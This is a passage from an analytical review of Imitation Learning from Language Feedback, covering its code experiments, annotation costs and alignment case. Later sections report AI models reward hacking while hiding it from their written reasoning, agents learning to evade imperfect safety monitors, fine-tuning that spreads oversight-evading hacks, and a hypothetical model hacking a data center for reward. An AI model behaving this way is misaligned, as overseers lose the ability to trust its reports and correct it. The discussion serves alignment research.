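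The benefit seems to come from correcting the model's own attempts, whether a person or a model makes the correction. The human repairs are the best evidence for this. People wrote them, as they did the reference solutions, but the repairs were small edits of CodeGen-Mono's own programs, and training on them worked about as well as ILF. The amount of training may matter too. With 78 examples and the settings listed in the appendix, fine-tuning updated the model at most 15 times, too few to learn much from programs in an unfamiliar style.

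If models learn best from familiar programs, the obvious alternative to ILF is to train the model on its own correct programs, which need no annotators. CodeGen-Mono had solved about 650 of the 974 exercises at least once in 30 attempts, but the results table does not include a model trained on those solutions. In the summarization study, the corresponding control, training on unrefined first summaries, accounted for about half of ILF's gain over FeedME. Without such a control for code, it is unclear how much ILF gained by training on exercises that the model had never solved.

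### Human and model-written feedback

The group also had InstructGPT write both the feedback and the refinements in place of the annotators. Training CodeGen-Mono on the results did not improve it, and made it worse when InstructGPT's prompt contained only one example. Using 50, 100 or 200 exercises improved the model modestly, but it never matched ILF.

The researchers then read 50 comments from each source. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. All the programs were faulty, but 14 percent of InstructGPT's comments identified nothing to fix, and another 8 percent were irrelevant. One exercise was to count the letters in a string that occupy the same position as they do in the alphabet. CodeGen-Mono's program counted capital letters instead. The annotator explained the mistake at length and suggested a second counter to keep track of the alphabet,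 while InstructGPT wrote "Great job!" Across the full dataset, human comments averaged 69 words and InstructGPT's averaged 24.

Poor comments may not be the main reason for the poor result. InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its feedback was wrong, and the test filter removed the rest. In the review responses, the authors say the result was poor because InstructGPT often ignored CodeGen-Mono's program and wrote a new solution, so CodeGen-Mono had to learn an unfamiliar approach. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it changed both who wrote the feedback and who wrote the refinements. Giving InstructGPT's comments to the trained refinement model would have isolated the effect of the feedback. The group expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved.

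The more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the refinement model produced a working program. Chen and colleagues propose splitting such feedback into steps and having the model fix one bug at a time. The test filter removes many of the hardest cases, so the 78 training programs probably overrepresent exercises where the first attempt was nearly right.

### How much human work ILF needed

Both abstracts describe ILF as more sample-efficient than training on demonstrations, which are correct answers for the model to imitate. The same researchers contradict this in their post *Imitation learning from language feedback*, writing that "we do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency in our papers."

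The papers also undercount the feedback, reporting 122 pieces instead of 172. Their total includes 44 pieces for training the refinement model and 78 for the refinements in the final training set. It omits the comments annotators had to write on another 50 exercises, which the refinement model failed, out of the 128 it received comments on. Training the refinement model also required 44 human repairs, which are not part of the 172. The review responses give the number of code examples as under 100, which can only refer to the final 78.

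Each annotated sample, a comment and a human repair, took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. At that rate the 172 samples took about 77 hours and cost about $4,000. ILF itself did not need the repairs for the 128 exercises, but the group did not time comments and repairs separately, so the cost of the feedback alone is unknown.

A reviewer objected that the experiment did not show any saving in human effort. ILF as tested used both human repairs and comments, while training on human repairs requires only the repairs. The reviewer described the main code result as an improvement from 33 to 36 percent in pass@1, with no change in pass@10, "using strictly more data."

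The comparison favored ILF more than the reviewer's objection implies. The group trained the human-repair model only on the 78 exercises where the refinement model had succeeded. The annotators had written working repairs for all 128, so the group could have trained it on 64 percent more programs, including repairs for exercises where the refinement model had failed. ILF led by only 3 points, so it might well have lost to a model trained on the full set.

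The researchers answered that ILF does not depend on human repairs, because a strong enough model can write the repairs without special training. To show this, they gave the human comments to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two worked examples in the prompt. Training CodeGen-Mono on the models' repairs gave a pass@1 of 34 percent with GPT-3.5 and 32 percent with GPT-4, close to the 33 percent from human repairs.

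This answers the objection about extra data, but it means dropping the claim that ILF beats human repairs. Another problem is that GPT-4 could probably have solved many of these beginners' exercises without reading a comment, so CodeGen-Mono may have learned more from GPT-4's programming ability than from the annotators' feedback. The missing control without feedback would have been especially useful here.

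Comments might still replace human repairs with less work for annotators. Chen and colleagues argue that describing a bug often takes less work than fixing it, since a fix may also require restructuring the code, reading documentation and testing. For short programs the saving may be small, as it was for summaries, because an annotator who has found the bug and explained the solution has already done much of the work. The group also used the repairs for quality control in this study, discarding any comment whose author could not produce a working program. Annotators who wrote only comments would work faster, but more of their comments might be wrong.

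## The case for ILF as an alignment method, and what later work shows

The ILF authors' safety case, set out in the Alignment Forum post *Imitation learning from language feedback*, rests on argument. The experiments in the two 2023 papers measured the quality of summaries and programs. They did not measure how often a trained model games its objective (reward hacking), tells people what they want to hear (sycophancy) or learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training (misgeneralization). The nearest thing to a safety measurement was the KL divergence from the original model, on which ILF did worse than the other kinds of fine-tuning. One commenter on the post worried that a paper on writing more accurate code mainly advanced a dangerous capability.

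### What a comment can tell a model

The post argues that written feedback leaves a model fewer ways to misinterpret what people want because it carries more information than a comparison. Comparing two outputs provides at most one bit, while a comment can name the fault and suggest a fix, using concepts that language models have already learned from human writing.

The post at first confused misspecification with misgeneralization, two ways a model can misread people. In misspecification, the training signal favors the wrong thing, as when a reward model gives flattery a high score. In misgeneralization, the signal is right on every training example, but the model learns a different goal that also fits them. A commenter pointed out that the works the post cited were about misgeneralization, and the authors agreed and corrected the text. The post's own example is also misgeneralization, because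 the learner cannot tell whether it won approval by reaching the goal or by running to the right.

A comment would settle that question for anyone who read it, but ILF discards the comment before the training step. Suppose the goal is on the right in every training example. A person writes that the learner should run to the goal, and the refinement model produces a run to the goal, which goes to the right. Training on that run leaves the same ambiguity. The refinement still contains more information than a comparison, but so does any answer a person writes from scratch.

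### Tests of text feedback against rewards

Three papers from 2026 compare written feedback with numerical rewards. In the first, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters attempt a problem, read a critique by a model with 235 billion, and try again. After training, the smaller model had to answer on its first attempt, without a critique.

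They tried two ways of training the model. Self-distillation teaches the model to give its second answer when it sees only the original problem. It raises the probability of second answers that score above the average first attempt and lowers the probability of those that score below. Feedback modeling uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the critique. This puts the critique into the training data, which ILF never does. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem.

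| Test | Before training | GRPO, reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

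The gains on puzzles are too large to be noise. The mathematics gains are small, and the lead on AIME24 is about one problem out of 30.

Song and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the ILF experiments lacked. When they replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, beyond the second attempt. However, the experiment can't separate the value of written feedback from the value of a much stronger teacher. A critic with 235 billion parameters can probably solve many of these problems, and its critiques may pass on part of the solution.

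The same paper treats ILF's training step as a special case of self-distillation in which a correct rewrite gets a weight of one and an incorrect rewrite gets zero, so the model learns nothing from failures. When the group added this loss to reinforcement learning, it did worse than self-distillation on both Knights and Knaves and mathematics. Another finding supports ILF's omission of the importance weights that its derivation calls for. The group tried similar weights to correct for the model seeing a critique when it writes its second answers, but the weights varied so much that they made training unstable, and leaving them out worked better. This is a more convincing reason to drop them than the ILF paper's assumption that all refinements are about equally probable.

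*Text2Grad* includes ILF as a baseline and uses the ILF group's Reddit data for the summarization test. In Text2Grad's method, GPT-4o critiques an output and then marks the good and bad phrases. A reward model learns to do the same, and each token gets +1 if it is in a good phrase or −1 if it is in a bad one. PPO then trains the language model on those rewards. The table compares this method with PPO on a single score per output. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human summary, the code score averages pass@1 over four benchmarks, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's.

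| Test | PPO, single score | ILF | Text2Grad without explanations | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, pass@1 | 62.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions, AlpacaEval | 32.4% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

ILF matched PPO on summaries and code and did slightly worse on general questions. That is a respectable result for a simpler method, though on code neither method changed the model's score much from the 61.1 percent it had before training. The summaries were also scored by their overlap with a human summary, which is a poor substitute for the human judges used in the original study.

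When GPT-4o marked the phrases directly, without explaining first, the code score fell by 6.9 points, to below PPO's. Explaining first evidently helped, perhaps by making GPT-4o's marks more accurate, since the language model only ever receives a number for each token. Song and colleagues similarly criticize this approach for reducing text to the same sort of numerical signal as regular reinforcement learning.

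A third method, from Huang, Cheng and colleagues' *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), resembles ILF more closely. It collects a model's failed attempts at a task, with a critique of each, and has the model write new versions from the whole set. When every original attempt has failed, the method replaces one of them with a successful rewrite. A model trained by reinforcement learning on scores alone would learn nothing from such a task, because all the attempts have the same reward. The ILF code study also used feedback on exercises where all 30 of the model's programs had failed. On open-ended requests, the 2026 method reached the baseline's final performance in a little under half as many training steps.

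All three papers support the claim that a model can learn more from comments than from scores. However, their methods use reinforcement learning, which ILF was supposed to avoid, and their benchmarks measure task performance. A model could improve on every benchmark and still misinterpret what people want in situations the benchmarks don't cover.

### Supervising the process

The post's next argument concerns process-based supervision, in which people judge each step of a model's work instead of only the result. A model that learns from results alone can reach them by any method that works. The post's extreme example is a model that hacks a data center to set its own reward very high. Someone who comments on each step could object before the model gets that far.

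ILF as tested did not work this way. Annotators commented on finished summaries and programs, and the refinements were also finished texts. The programs were selected using unit tests, which are a clear example of judging by results. If a refinement had passed by exploiting a gap in the tests, ILF would have trained the model on it.

The post calls the training procedure process-based for a different reason: each refinement gives gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the model, a specific target to move toward. That is true of all supervised fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on reference solutions that nobody has commented on. This property concerns how the model's parameters change and has little to do with whether anyone checked the model's reasoning. The post also suggests real process supervision, such as commenting on each step while a model writes, runs and rewrites a program,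 but the group never tested it.

A small, later training run at Google shows how feedback on reasoning can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

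If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, hacks the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less often. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

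This was a numerical penalty, and written comments might do better, since they can explain that the problem is taking the shortcut, not mentioning it. But ILF would pass that explanation on only through a rewrite. Fine-tuning may teach honest work if the refinement model rewrites both the reasoning and the answer, but it will teach concealment if the model deletes the mention of the shortcut from the reasoning and leaves the shortcut in the answer. Applying ILF to reasoning would therefore require a selection step that checks whether the reasoning still matches the answer. InstructRM does not check this, because it judges whether the new text incorporates the feedback.

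### Is supervised fine-tuning safer?

The authors write that ILF could be a viable alternative to RLHF if supervised fine-tuning proves safer than reinforcement learning. They say alignment researchers have long debated whether it is.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives one reason to think it might. Baum analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds 2 points to the expected mission reward, the penalty is 10 points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The expected penalty is then 1 point, so the agent gains 1 point on average by breaking the rule. Training will favor treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, and further training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor.

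ILF puts less pressure of this kind on a model. An annotator may overlook a violation in a first draft, the refinement may keep it, and the fine-tuned model will then copy it. But ILF does not reward the model's own attempts, so it does not train the model to find new violations that annotators would miss. This seems to be the best safety argument for ILF, and it depends on keeping the selection step weak.

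Choosing the refinement with the highest score is also optimization. A commenter on the post noted that RLHF produces nonsense when developers push too hard for reward, and asked whether the same happens when they select for whichever text "best incorporates the feedback." Choosing the best of five candidates is mild optimization. It can shift the distribution of refinements by about 0.8 nats, according to the formula that gave 3.17 nats for best-of-64. More candidates or more rounds would strengthen the optimization, and a refinement that only echoed the feedback's wording might then score highest. The ILF experiments did not optimize hard enough to show whether this happens.

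The authors themselves raise a concern from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Supervised training produces a model that predicts text. As AI systems write more of the text online, such a model may increasingly predict what an AI would write, possibly a malicious one. ILF is especially exposed to this risk because its training examples are all AI-written. One remedy the post lists is removing AI-generated text from the training data, which would leave ILF with nothing to train on. The authors suggest instructing the refinement model to write as much like a human as possible and selecting the refinements that seem most human, but they concede that the risk would remain.

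Later evidence suggests that supervised training can shape a model's behavior for better or worse, and that the content of the examples matters a great deal. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers trace most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. They had not expected this, and they caution against assuming that it holds for other models.

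*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* shows the worse case. Researchers fine-tuned models on reward hacks that did only minor harm, and the rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior spread. Even so, supervised fine-tuning offers little protection if bad examples get through the selection step, and a few unit tests or a question to InstructRM would not reliably stop them.

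The general debate remains open. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and noted that the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. A direct test for ILF would train one copy of a model with ILF and another with RLHF until both performed a task equally well, then compare how often each engaged in reward hacking or flattery.

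### Work that people cannot judge

The case for ILF assumes that people can tell good work from bad. The post's authors acknowledge that ILF faces the problem of scalable oversight as much as RLHF does: how to supervise models on work that people struggle to judge. For example, a reviewer who cannot find the flaw in a long proof cannot write a useful comment about it. The authors write that ILF may not be reliable for alignment if this problem remains unsolved.

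They also concede that ILF cannot simply replace RLHF. RLHF trains a reward model on people's judgments, and that model can score any number of new outputs without further human work, whereas ILF needs a new comment for every output it improves. Best-of-64 sampling with such a reward model had also beaten ILF on summaries. They hoped that more rounds of ILF would close the gap, and that models would eventually write the comments.

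Anthropic had already built a method around model-written comments, Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. The post describes its first stage as a single iteration of ILF. A model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. The developers then show it a principle from a short written list, the constitution, and ask it to criticize its answer against that principle. The model rewrites the answer to address the criticism, and can repeat the process with another principle. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers. People write the principles once instead of commenting on each output, which removes the labor that limits ILF.

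But Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers. For their larger models, asking for a revision without any criticism worked about as well. The same was partly true of the ILF summaries, where about half of the improvement from refinement came from simply asking for a better summary. Constitutional AI also has a second stage, in which a model compares pairs of answers and reinforcement learning trains on its preferences, so here too critique and revision prepare a model for reinforcement learning instead of replacing it.

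Automated criticism also risks teaching a model to follow criticism that is wrong. InstructRM doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether a refinement follows the comment. In the code study, the researchers had discarded the incorrect comments, so the refinement model never saw a comment it should have ignored. Unit tests can't catch a bad rewrite when the task is summarizing a long technical report, and a reader who needs a model's help to judge the summary may not notice that the criticism was wrong.

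Models have become much better critics since InstructGPT wrote "Great job!" about a faulty program, and training can improve them further. Song and colleagues had their model criticize and revise its own answers for up to five rounds after training. Training the model to predict an outside critic's comments made this self-correction considerably more effective, although the gains leveled off after a few rounds. The outside critic was a much larger model. The strongest models have no larger critic to learn from, so the comments would have to come from people, weaker models or the model itself.
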